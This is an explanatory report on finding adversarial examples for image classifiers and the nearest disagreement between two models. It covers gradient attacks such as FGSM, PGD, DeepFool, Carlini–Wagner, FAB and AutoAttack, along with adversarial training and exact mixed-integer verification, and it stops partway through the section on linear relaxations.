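# Finding nearby adversarial examples: gradient search, and exact search for the nearest disagreement between two models

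## What is an adversarial example, and what is a nearest disagreement?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph. The model recognises the object in the original but names a different one after someone changes the pixel values by amounts too small to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term after producing such an image from every sample they tried, on every network they studied. Biggio and colleagues found the same effect independently, and Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, note that people working on spam filters had seen the same kind of attack much earlier.

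There are two broad ways to look for an adversarial example. *Gradient search* starts from a known input (the data point, x0) and moves it step by step in directions that make the model's answer worse. It is fast, but it can miss examples, so a failed search doesn't prove that none exist. *Complete search* uses an exact solver that, given enough time, either returns a valid example or proves that the search region contains none. Both methods can also search for a *disagreement* between two models, which is an input that they assign to different classes. People mostly do this after changing a model, to check that it still behaves as before. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) mentions changes such as pruning (deleting some of a network's weights), retraining and quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits).

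### Scores, margin and gradient

A classifier takes an input x, here an image given as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes one score per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. In a neural network, the scores are usually the *logits*, the raw numbers computed just before the final step, softmax. Softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 and can be treated as probabilities. It keeps their order, so the answer is the same before and after softmax.

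Say a digit classifier gives a picture of a 4 a score of 7.1 for "4", 5.8 for "9" and less for everything else. Its *margin* is then 7.1 − 5.8 = 1.3. In general, if c is the class that the model chooses at x0 and s_j(x) is its score for class j,

margin(x) = s_c(x) − max { s_j(x) : j ≠ c }.

The class c stays fixed as x moves away from x0. The model outputs c while the margin is positive and another class when it is negative. The inputs where the margin is zero make up the *decision boundary* around class c. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) look for the point on this boundary closest to a given image, which they call the closest flip point. They use ordinary numerical optimisation and acknowledge that this may not find the closest one, because the problem is not convex and the search can stop at a local minimum when a lower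 one exists elsewhere.

The other tool is the gradient. A *loss* is a number that grows as the model's scores move away from a given label. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights. The same calculus can compute how the loss changes with each pixel while the weights stay fixed. The list of these rates of change is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If the entry for one pixel is 3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.03. This figure is approximate because the gradient describes the model only very near the current input.

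### Measuring how near

Which input is nearest depends on how distance is measured, and the literature mostly uses three measures. For example, x0 = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) is an image with three pixels, and A and B are two altered versions of it.

| | Pixels | Change | L1 (sum of the changes) | L2 (root of the summed squares) | L∞ (largest single change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 0.5, 0.7) | +0.1, 0, −0.2 | 0.30 | √0.05 ≈ 0.22 | 0.20 |
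| B | (0.35, 0.65, 0.75) | +0.15, +0.15, −0.15 | 0.45 | √0.0675 ≈ 0.26 | 0.15 |

A is nearer to x0 under L1 and L2, and B is nearer under L∞. So which adversarial example is nearest can depend on the distance used, and a minimum distance means little unless we know which one was used. All three distances come from the formula ‖v‖_p = (Σ|v_i|^p)^(1/p), with p = 1, p = 2 and the limit as p → ∞.

L∞ limits how much each pixel can change, but not how many pixels change. In their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) explain that L1 and L∞ are popular among people who build exact solvers because both can be written as linear constraints. For images, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, rely on earlier work that found that such distances reasonably approximate how different two pictures look to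 a person, though they add that no distance measures this perfectly.

Papers also use different units for distance. Szegedy and colleagues report L2 after averaging over pixels, so their typical figure of 0.058 for a 784-pixel image corresponds to a plain L2 distance of 28 × 0.058, or about 1.6.

### Three search problems

Write f(x) for the class that model f chooses, g(x) for the choice of a second model g, and y0 for the correct label of x0. Every candidate x′ must also be a valid image, with its pixels between 0 and 1. The report's subject is then three problems:

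1. *Any error within the budget.* Find an x′ with ‖x′ − x0‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y0, or establish that none exists. The perturbation budget ε is the largest distance from x0 that the search may go.
2. *Nearest error.* Minimise ‖x′ − x0‖ subject to f(x′) ≠ y0.
3. *Nearest disagreement.* Minimise ‖x′ − x0‖ subject to f(x′) ≠ g(x′).

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, state the any-error and nearest-error problems in essentially this form. If the model is right at x0, the distance that solves the nearest-error problem is the *minimum distortion*, the distance from x0 to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. If the model is already wrong at x0, the nearest error is x0 itself, at distance zero, which is why searches normally start from inputs that the model gets right. (There is a wrinkle about ties. Unless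 a tie between two classes counts as an error, there is strictly no nearest error, only errors ever closer to the boundary. One either counts the tie or stops at a fixed precision.)

Some searches look for the nearest input that the model assigns to a particular wrong class. Repeating the search for every wrong class and keeping the closest result gives the nearest error overall.

Two models are *Top-1 equivalent* on a region when they choose the same class for every input in it, which means the region contains no disagreement. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) considers it far too strict to require this over all possible images, because most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise and it doesn't matter how two models classify noise. The region is therefore restricted to the neighbourhood of a real data point.

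### An error as a disagreement with a constant model

Let g be a model that returns y0 for every input. Then f(x′) ≠ g(x′) exactly when f(x′) ≠ y0, so finding the nearest disagreement between f and g is the same as finding the nearest error of f. A method that handles any pair of models therefore covers adversarial examples as a special case.

Using the dummy model assumes that the correct label does not change near x0. The model is wrong at x′ if its answer differs from the correct label of x′, but the dummy model only supplies the correct label of x0. Szegedy and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, because imperceptibly small changes to an image do not normally alter what it shows. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) call it "truth proximity" in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. They found three definitions of an adversarial example in use, which compare the model's answer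 at x′ with its own answer at x0, with the correct label of x0, or with the correct label of x′. If truth proximity holds and the model is right at x0, the same inputs count as adversarial under all three definitions.

Gourdeau and colleagues draw the line between "constant in the ball" robustness, which uses the label of x0 throughout, and "exact in the ball" robustness, which uses the correct label at each point. They prefer the exact version, but the constant one has a large practical advantage: it needs one label, and the dataset already contains it. The exact version needs a source of correct labels for every image near x0. (How far out the constant label can be trusted is a matter for later.)

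Comparing two real models needs no such assumption. Gourdeau and colleagues use a small lemma, which states that wherever two functions differ, any third function must differ from at least one of them. If the third function is the correct labelling, then at least one of the two models is wrong at every disagreement, and we know this without labelling x′. The comparison doesn't show which model is wrong, and it misses inputs where both models make the same mistake.

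Suppose f and g both assign x0 to class c, and let d_f and d_g be their minimum distortions. If these distances differ, the nearest disagreement is the nearest changed answer of the model with the smaller one. No disagreement can be nearer, because at least one model must have left class c for the two to disagree. If d_f is smaller, g still returns c at the point where f first changes its answer, so the models disagree there. (The dummy model never changes its answer, so d_g is infinite and the nearest disagreement is at distance d_f.) The nearest disagreement can lie farther out only if d_f and d_g are equal and both models switch to the same new class at the same inputs. For a network and a lightly pruned copy, the two distances may be too close to distinguish by measuring each separately, and a search may have to examine both models together.

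### The first search, and where searches start

Szegedy and colleagues posed the nearest-error problem with a target: given x0 and a wrong label l, find the smallest change r, in L2, such that the model labels x0 + r as l. They considered the exact computation too hard in general and replaced the condition on the label with a penalty, minimising

c·‖r‖ + loss(x0 + r, l), with every pixel of x0 + r between 0 and 1.

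Here c is a positive weight, not a class. The loss term is low when the model gives l a high score, so minimising it moves the image towards label l, while the other term keeps the image close to x0. Box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based routine that keeps pixel values within their valid range, minimises the sum of the two terms. An outer search tries different values of c to find the closest image with label l. The result would be exact if the loss were convex, but neural networks have non-convex losses, so the method finds a nearby adversarial example that is not guaranteed to be the nearest.

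The adversarial examples were surprisingly close to the original images. On AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 per pixel. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51% even though the images were barely readable. Adversarial examples are evidently rare among the inputs near an image, so random sampling is a poor way to find them.

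One of their experiments produced many disagreements, though that was not its purpose. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained a network of the same design on each half. They then distorted the test images, by an average of 0.062 per pixel, until the first network got every one wrong. The second network got only 5.9% of the distorted images wrong, so the two networks disagreed on the other 94%.

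The choice of starting point depends on the purpose. *Adversarial training* is a defence that generates adversarial examples for a model, retrains the model on them, and repeats. Its searches start from training inputs because the results go back into training. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, judged that L-BFGS had made this impractical, since every example needed its own compute-intensive optimisation. Evaluation mostly starts from test inputs. Tjeng and colleagues, for instance, measure *adversarial accuracy*, the fraction of the test set for which no change within the budget causes an error. Szegedy and colleagues started from test images in the experiment with the split training set, and from training images in an earlier comparison of six MNIST models.

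### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose a gradient search finds an error at distance 0.04 from x0. This gives an upper bound of 0.04 on the minimum distortion, but the search can't rule out a closer error. A proof that no error lies within 0.03 shows that the minimum distortion is greater than 0.03, which is a lower bound. Together, the two results place the minimum distortion between 0.03 and 0.04. Carlini and Wagner describe the evaluation of a network as a choice between finding an upper bound and proving a lower bound, and warn that an attack that often fails gives an upper bound too loose to be useful. Similarly, a weak proof gives a lower bound too close to zero to be useful.

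*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses binary search to find the nearest error. The search tracks δmax, the distance of the nearest error found so far, and δmin, the largest distance within which errors have been ruled out (zero at the start). In each round, an exact solver checks for errors within the distance halfway between the two. A counterexample lowers δmax, and a proof that there is none raises δmin. The search stops when the two are less than 0.001 apart, which takes at most six rounds if they start 0.04 apart. Repeatedly solving the any-error problem therefore solves the nearest-error problem to a chosen precision. The same procedure finds the nearest disagreement if the solver checks for inputs on which the two models differ instead of inputs on which one model errs.

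### Sound and complete

The lower bound can be trusted only if the verifier that proved it is *sound*, meaning that it never reports a proof of a false property. Here the property is "there is no error within ε of x0" or "f and g agree throughout this region". A search is *complete* if, given enough time, it either returns a valid example or proves that the region has none.

Papers define soundness and completeness slightly differently. Liu and colleagues count a false alarm, a reported violation that is not real, as a failure of completeness, and treat finishing in finitely many steps as a separate requirement. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) includes the requirement that counterexamples be genuine in soundness, and defines completeness as finishing in finite time. The difference rarely matters in practice, because running the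 model on a supposed counterexample easily exposes a false alarm, though a false proof can't be checked this way.

Many verifiers are sound but not complete. They replace the exact set of outputs the network can produce on the region with a larger, simpler set that contains it (a *relaxation*). Suppose the true margin never drops below 0.2 in the region, but the relaxed set allows values down to −0.1. The property is true, but the verifier cannot confirm it, so it returns "unknown". *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, contrasts such verifiers with exact solvers, which are complete. Gradient search is also incomplete, because it never produces proofs.

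A verifier's completeness depends on having enough time. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and leaves some questions open, although a longer limit will settle more of them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that the solvers behind some complete methods may also use heuristics that break soundness, a problem that grows when the model runs on actual hardware.

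## How does gradient search find an adversarial example near a data point?

The simplest model to search is a linear one, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, like an MNIST digit, and the weights average 0.1 in size, some positive and some negative. Brightening each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.1, and darkening each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.1, raises the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per pixel on average, or 7.84 in total. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.1 and each pixel goes up or down by 0.1 at random, the score typically moves by about 0.01 × √784 = 0.28.

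*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives εmn as the change in the score when each of n inputs changes by ε and the weights have average size m. The effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, while the L∞ distance stays at ε. If a margin of 1.3 between "4" and "9" is linear in the pixels, with weights of size 0.1, it reaches zero once every pixel has moved by 1.3 / (0.1 × 784) ≈ 0.017, which is about 4 of the 255 steps between black and white.

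### One step: the fast gradient sign method

A neural network isn't linear, but its gradient supplies a linear approximation near x0. If g is the gradient of the loss at x0 and v is a small change to the image, then

loss(x0 + v) ≈ loss(x0) + Σ g_i·v_i.

Suppose no pixel may change by more than ε. The sum is then largest when every v_i has size ε and the same sign as g_i, which gives the *fast gradient sign method*:

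x′ = x0 + ε·sign(g).

A pixel with a tiny gradient moves just as far as one with a large gradient, because the L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately. Under L2, the limit applies to all the pixel changes combined, and the best step follows g itself. To aim for a particular wrong class, the search moves against the gradient of the loss for that class instead.

For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the method is exact, meaning that no other change within the L∞ budget increases the loss more. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* trained such a model to tell MNIST 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. On all ten digits, a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. People can still read the digits even at ε = 0.25, because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white.

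Researchers disagree about how close to linear real networks are. The inventors of the fast gradient sign method took its success as evidence that networks are linear enough to share the weakness of linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on piecewise-linear networks. It found that the data point and its fast-gradient-sign example lay on different linear pieces, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. But Carlini and Wagner followed the target class's logit along the line from an image to its adversarial example and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, since a path with many slight bends can still be nearly straight. For the search, it matters more whether the gradient signs computed at x0 are still right at distance ε. If they aren't, the obvious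 remedy is to compute the gradient more than once.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) does this. Earlier work had already split the single signed step into several smaller ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added random starting points and made PGD the usual way to test a network. Under L∞ it works as follows:

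1. Pick a random point within ε of x0.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Add α·sign(gradient), where α is the step size and is smaller than ε.
4. Project back into the ε-ball: any pixel that is now more than ε from its value in x0 returns to the limit.
5. Clip every pixel to the range from 0 to 1.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, and check whether the model's answer is wrong.
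7. If it isn't, restart from a new random point.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and α = 0.03. A pixel that was 0.50 in x0 and is now 0.59 would move to 0.62, and the projection returns it to 0.60. A pixel that was 0.95 and is now 0.99 would move to 1.02, which is within the budget but is not a valid brightness, so clipping sets it to 1.00. Under L2, if the whole change is longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε.

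(The name says "descent" although the loss goes up. Raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

PGD uses random starts because the loss has many local maxima, and a run that reaches one stops improving. To see how much the start matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. (CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.) The runs ended far apart, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no method using only gradients would find much better maxima, though they acknowledged that isolated higher ones might exist.

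Restarts can still help when they reach similar losses. Their hardened MNIST network kept 93.2% accuracy against one run of 40 steps at ε = 0.3, but only 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps. The longer search found errors on an additional 4% or so of the test images.

The fast gradient sign method and PGD both address the any-error problem, but neither provides the proof it requires when there is no error. Neither method minimizes the distance to x0 within the ball, so the distance to the example it finds is a poor estimate of the minimum distortion. To estimate the minimum distortion with these methods, one has to vary ε and find the smallest value at which the attack still succeeds. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks, does this with ten values of ε and a total of 2,000 passes through the network, which allows about 200 passes per value, or 100 steps of PGD.

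### Methods that minimise the distance

*DeepFool* goes for the nearest-error problem directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started again from the linear case, where the nearest error has an exact formula. Let c be the original class and g_j the gradient of s_c − s_j, the original class's lead over class j. In a linear model the L2 distance to the boundary with class j is

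(s_c(x) − s_j(x)) / ‖g_j‖₂,

and the shortest way there runs straight against g_j. With a lead of 1.3 and 784 weights of size 0.1, the length of g_j is 2.8, so the boundary is 1.3 / 2.8 ≈ 0.46 away. Replacing ‖g_j‖₂ by the sum of the absolute weights, 78.4, gives the L∞ distance of 0.017 from before.

For a real network, DeepFool treats the model as linear at the current point, computes this distance for every other class and moves to the closest estimated boundary. Because the network isn't linear, the point usually lands a little off the true boundary, so DeepFool repeats the calculation from there until the model's answer changes. It then lengthens the total change to the input by 2% to make sure the result is past the boundary.

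On an MNIST network, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image and needed a change averaging 20% of the image's L2 length. Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS search took more than 4 seconds and needed 25%. The fast gradient sign method took 20 milliseconds and needed 100%, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage because it used one ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, and measured in L2 a method designed for L∞. DeepFool is greedy. Each step takes the shortest way from the current point, which is no longer x0 after the first step, so the search may not find the smallest change, as the DeepFool paper acknowledges.

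#### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner kept Szegedy and colleagues' idea of adding a penalty to the distance but changed the penalty. For a target class t, their L2 attack minimises

‖x′ − x0‖² + c·max( max { s_j(x′) : j ≠ t } − s_t(x′), 0 ).

Here the positive weight c multiplies the penalty. The penalty is a *margin loss*, which measures how far class t is behind the leading class. Once t has caught up, the penalty is zero and only the distance is left to reduce.

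They chose this penalty by comparing seven candidates, which produced distances that differed by up to a factor of three. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss and the one used in most earlier attacks, did worst. Its gradient averaged about one millionth at the original image and about one half at the closest adversarial example. A weight c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large once the search has left the original image, and the search then moves toward the target class without keeping the distance small. The margin loss changes much more evenly, so one value of c can work for the whole search.

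The attack chooses c by binary search, looking for the smallest value that works, which is usually the best. On MNIST, it rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but found examples farther from the original image. In their comparison, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 steps of Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, for each. They wrote every pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimised w, which can take any value while the pixel stays between 0 and 1. At the end they rounded the pixels to the 256 levels of a real image file. The changes were often small enough for this rounding to undo the attack.

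L∞ needed a different design because the L∞ distance depends only on the pixel that has changed most, so the gradient of this distance doesn't reduce the change to any other pixel, even one that has changed almost as much. Gradient descent gets stuck alternating between two such pixels, reducing the change to one while the change to the other grows. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% each time the search kept all changes below it.

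The attack solves the nearest-error problem for one target class at a time, so finding the nearest error overall takes one run per wrong class.

#### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

DeepFool is quick and tends to overshoot; Carlini and Wagner's attack is careful and slow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, tried to get closer results at a cost nearer to DeepFool's. Their attack, FAB for short, also treats the model as linear at the current point and picks the closest estimated boundary, which is a flat surface. It then does several things that DeepFool does not:

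- It finds two valid images on this surface, the one nearest the current point and the one nearest x0, and moves to a weighted average of them. This pulls each step back towards x0. The pull weakens as the current point nears the boundary, since the linear estimate is most reliable close to where the attack computed it.
- When the answer changes, it doesn't stop. It records the result if it is the closest so far, moves 10% of the way back to x0 and carries on from there.
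- After the last step, it searches the straight line between x0 and the best result for a point closer to the boundary.

FAB follows the boundary to look for points closer to x0, whereas DeepFool stops at the first crossing. FAB needs no step size, and multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant doesn't affect it. A single run also gives a distance for each image, which is enough to count how many images the attack breaks at any ε, while PGD needs a new run for every ε.

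Methods for the two problems have become more alike. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) turns an improved PGD into a nearest-error search by varying the size of the ball during the run. If a step finds an error, the ball shrinks towards that error's distance from the data point; otherwise, it grows.

### AutoAttack, the standard ensemble

Someone who tests a new defence with PGD must choose the loss, the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts. Poor choices make the defence look stronger than it is, and the person choosing often has a stake in the defence. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes how sensitive such tests are to the configuration of the attack and to details of its implementation. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, proposed a fixed set of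 four attacks with nothing left to choose, which they called AutoAttack. It consists of:

- *Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.* Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check have raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. Each step also keeps some of the direction of the previous one. The attack makes one run of 100 steps.
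- *Auto-PGD with a ratio loss.* This makes a run of 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores at x0.
- *FAB*, also with 100 steps for each of nine target classes.
- *Square Attack*, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes and looks only at the scores that come back, for up to 5,000 tries.

The ratio loss avoids a problem that cross-entropy has when a model's scores are far apart. The digit classifier's scores are 7.1 for "4", 5.8 for "9" and, say, 2.1 for the next class. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change its answers, but it raises the margin of "4" over "9" from 1.3 to 130. Softmax then gives "4" a probability that the computer rounds to exactly 1, so the gradient of the cross-entropy is zero and PGD has no direction to step in. Croce and Hein's basic ratio loss is minus the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest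 scores. Here it is −1.3 / 5.0 = −0.26 with either set of scores. The targeted runs use a variant of this loss.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. The *robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly both before and after the attacks. This is an upper bound on the adversarial accuracy, since all four attacks may miss an error that exists.

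Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the other model, it came within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which the original team had obtained with 180 restarts of PGD. The results also show why one attack is not enough. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89% accuracy against Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0% with the ratio loss. On another, FAB found no errors, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79% to 20%.

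Because AutoAttack has nothing to tune, results from different groups became comparable, and RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, adopted it for scoring. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) calls AutoAttack the standard benchmark for robustness, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as RobustBench's standard tool. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

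In practice, people change the settings, mostly to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, cut the steps from 100 to 40 and tested only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. The paper argues that FAB was ineffective against its models and that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed within a few steps. Both claims may well be right, and the paper tested all the models in its comparison the same way. But leaving out attacks and steps can only raise the measured robustness, so its figures are not directly comparable with RobustBench's.

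Scionis and colleagues make the more basic criticism that AutoAttack tests at a single ε, even though the ranking of models can change with ε. When they varied ε under L2, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. AutoAttack also doesn't show how far its result is from the true worst case, and it uses a fixed amount of compute, so a tester can't use less for a rough answer or more for a better one.

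Their alternative combines several minimum-distance attacks, chosen to give the best results for a set number of passes. They scored each ensemble by how close it came, over all perturbation budgets, to the best results of their whole collection of attacks. With 12,000 passes, their ensembles equalled or beat AutoAttack on all 13 held-out models under L1, on 12 under L2 and on 10 under L∞. The L∞ differences were all below one percentage point. The scoring somewhat favours their ensembles, because the reference results come from the same collection of attacks, and they had to estimate AutoAttack's curve from ten values of ε. The case against using a single ε doesn't depend on this comparison and seems to me much the stronger part of the paper. Their method improves the estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but the best result of many attacks is still only an upper bound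 on that distance.

### What the searches cost

Two operations take nearly all the computing time. A *forward pass* (F) runs the network on an input to get its scores, and a *backward pass* (B) computes a gradient. The table gives the computing time for one data point, where K is the number of classes.

| Method | Problem it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | Any error within ε | 1 F + 1 B |
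| PGD | Any error within ε | 1 F + 1 B per step, for every restart |
| DeepFool | Nearest error | 1 F + K B per step |
| Carlini–Wagner, with 20 values of c | Nearest error in one target class | Up to 200,000 F + 200,000 B |
| FAB | Nearest error | 2 F + 1 B per step, plus 3 F per restart |
| AutoAttack | Any error within ε | Up to 7,827 F + 1,900 B |

The first two rows leave out the final forward pass that checks the answer. FAB's single backward pass applies when the target class is fixed. Without a target, FAB needs a gradient for every class, like DeepFool. AutoAttack uses the targeted version because there can be many classes, such as the 1,000 in ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

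Carlini and Wagner's figure is for one target, so covering the nine wrong digits on MNIST could take 1.8 million passes of each kind. They chose 10,000 steps to be thorough, and note that in 92% of cases the optimiser came within 5% of its best value in the first 1,000 steps. The AutoAttack row is the total for its four components at their settings, about 9,700 passes, more than half of them for Square Attack. Scionis and colleagues give a lower maximum of 7,566 for their L2 tests. Once one attack has broken an image, the later attacks skip it, so only images that withstand every attack need the full number of passes.

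### Adversarial training

Cheap searches made adversarial training practical. It runs a search from each training image and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on what the search has found. Mądry and colleagues write this as one problem inside another:

minimise over the weights: the average over training images of max { loss(x0 + v, y0) : ‖v‖ ≤ ε }.

The inner maximization is the kind of problem PGD works on when it attacks a trained network, with a training image as the data point. The outer minimization is ordinary training. Training has to repeat the search each time an image comes up, because the weights have changed since the last search and the old adversarial examples may no longer work.

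Adversarial training gives the altered image the original's label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* compares this to requesting labels for new images and having a simple rule copy them from nearby ones. The method therefore assumes truth proximity, meaning that nearby images have the same true label. This assumption fails at ε = 0.5, because changing each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey.

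That paper made the altered images with the fast gradient sign method and gave them the same weight in the loss as the originals. Its network's error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Accuracy on ordinary digits also improved slightly, and a larger network reached an error rate of 0.78%. But Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained this way at large ε had learnt to handle only the narrow set of examples that the one-step method produces, and PGD still fooled them.

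A search that stops short of the maximum makes the loss look lower than it is, and training can then reduce the measured loss by making the search fail instead of making the model robust. Mądry and colleagues concluded that training needs the strongest search that is computationally practical, and used PGD with 40 steps on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Network size also mattered, because small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class.

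They used no restarts in training, since each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up. The search still takes most of the computation. An ordinary weight update takes one forward and one backward pass per image. With 7 steps of PGD it takes eight of each, and with 40 steps, 41. A Carlini–Wagner search with 20 values of c and 10,000 steps for each value would take about 200,000 of each.

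## How does an exact solver find the nearest adversarial example?

Exact solvers work best on networks made of *ReLU* units. Each unit adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs to get z, then outputs y = max(0, z). The unit is on and outputs z when z is positive, and is off and outputs zero when z is negative. Both rules are linear, so once we fix which units are on, each layer is a linear function of the layer before it, and the scores are linear functions of the pixels. The inputs that produce a given on/off pattern form a region with flat sides, because each unit adds one linear condition, either z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0.

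Inside one such region, at least for L1 and L∞ distance, the nearest input that the model assigns to a particular wrong class is the solution to a *linear program*, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Standard algorithms solve linear programs exactly. In principle, one could solve the linear programs for every on/off pattern and keep the closest result. This complete search would prove that nothing closer exists. But n units have up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is more than 10¹⁸ for 60 units. Practical solvers differ mainly in how they avoid checking most of these patterns.

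### An example with one input

Consider a network with a single input x, a single ReLU unit and the margin

m(x) = 0.8 − x − 5.5·ReLU(−x − 0.1).

The data point is x0 = 0, where the margin is 0.8. The perturbation budget is ε = 0.5 and x, unlike a pixel, can be negative, so the search covers the inputs from −0.5 to 0.5.

At x = 0 the unit is off and the margin falls by 1 for each unit increase in x. A gradient search that lowers the margin therefore moves right until it reaches the limit at 0.5, where the margin is still 0.3, and finds no error. To the left of −0.1 the unit is on and the slope has the opposite sign, so a search that starts there moves left and does find an error. A random starting point lands in that region with probability 0.4, so five random starts all fall outside it with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Tjeng and colleagues similarly describe the success rate of PGD as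 the fraction of the region from which the search leads to an adversarial example.

DeepFool also goes the wrong way. From x = 0, its linear estimate puts the decision boundary at 0.8. A boundary does exist there, but it is outside the budget and much farther away than the nearest one.

An exact search looks at both states of the unit:

- **Off.** This requires −x − 0.1 ≤ 0, so x ≥ −0.1. The margin is 0.8 − x, which is at least 0.3 everywhere up to x = 0.5. This case contains no error.
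- **On.** This requires x ≤ −0.1. The margin is 0.8 − x − 5.5(−x − 0.1) = 1.35 + 4.5x, which reaches zero at x = −0.3.

The minimum distortion is therefore 0.3, and the two cases together prove it.

### The mixed-integer encoding

Tjeng and colleagues write all the cases as a single problem. Each ReLU unit gets an extra variable a, which must be 0 (off) or 1 (on). Let l and u be a lower and an upper bound on z over the search region, with l below zero and u above it. Four constraints then describe the unit:

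- y ≥ z
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 0, the constraint y ≤ u·a becomes y ≤ 0, so y must be 0, and y ≥ z then forces z to be zero or negative. The last constraint becomes y ≤ z − l, which has no effect because z is never below l. If a = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z, so y equals z, and y ≥ 0 forces z to be zero or positive. The constraint y ≤ u·a becomes y ≤ u, which has no effect. The only values that satisfy all four constraints are those that a ReLU unit can produce.

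The result is a *mixed-integer linear program*, in which the constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. Requiring the model's answer to change adds one more whole-number variable for each class that could have the highest score. To minimise L∞ distance, the encoding adds a variable d that must be at least as large as the absolute change to every pixel, and the solver minimises d. L1 needs one such variable per pixel, and the solver minimises their sum. L2 makes the objective quadratic, which some solvers can also handle.

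#### What happens if a can be a fraction

Solvers first let each a take any value from 0 to 1, rather than trying both 0 and 1. This relaxation turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, which is easy to solve but allows outputs that the network can't produce.

In the one-input example, the relaxation wrongly makes the data point itself look adversarial, at distance zero. Over the search region, z = −x − 0.1 lies between l = −0.6 and u = 0.4. At the data point, x = 0, so z is −0.1 and the real unit outputs 0. The relaxed constraints require only that y ≤ 0.4a and y ≤ 0.5 − 0.6a. With a = 0.5, both allow y = 0.2, which makes the margin 0.8 − 5.5 × 0.2 = −0.3.

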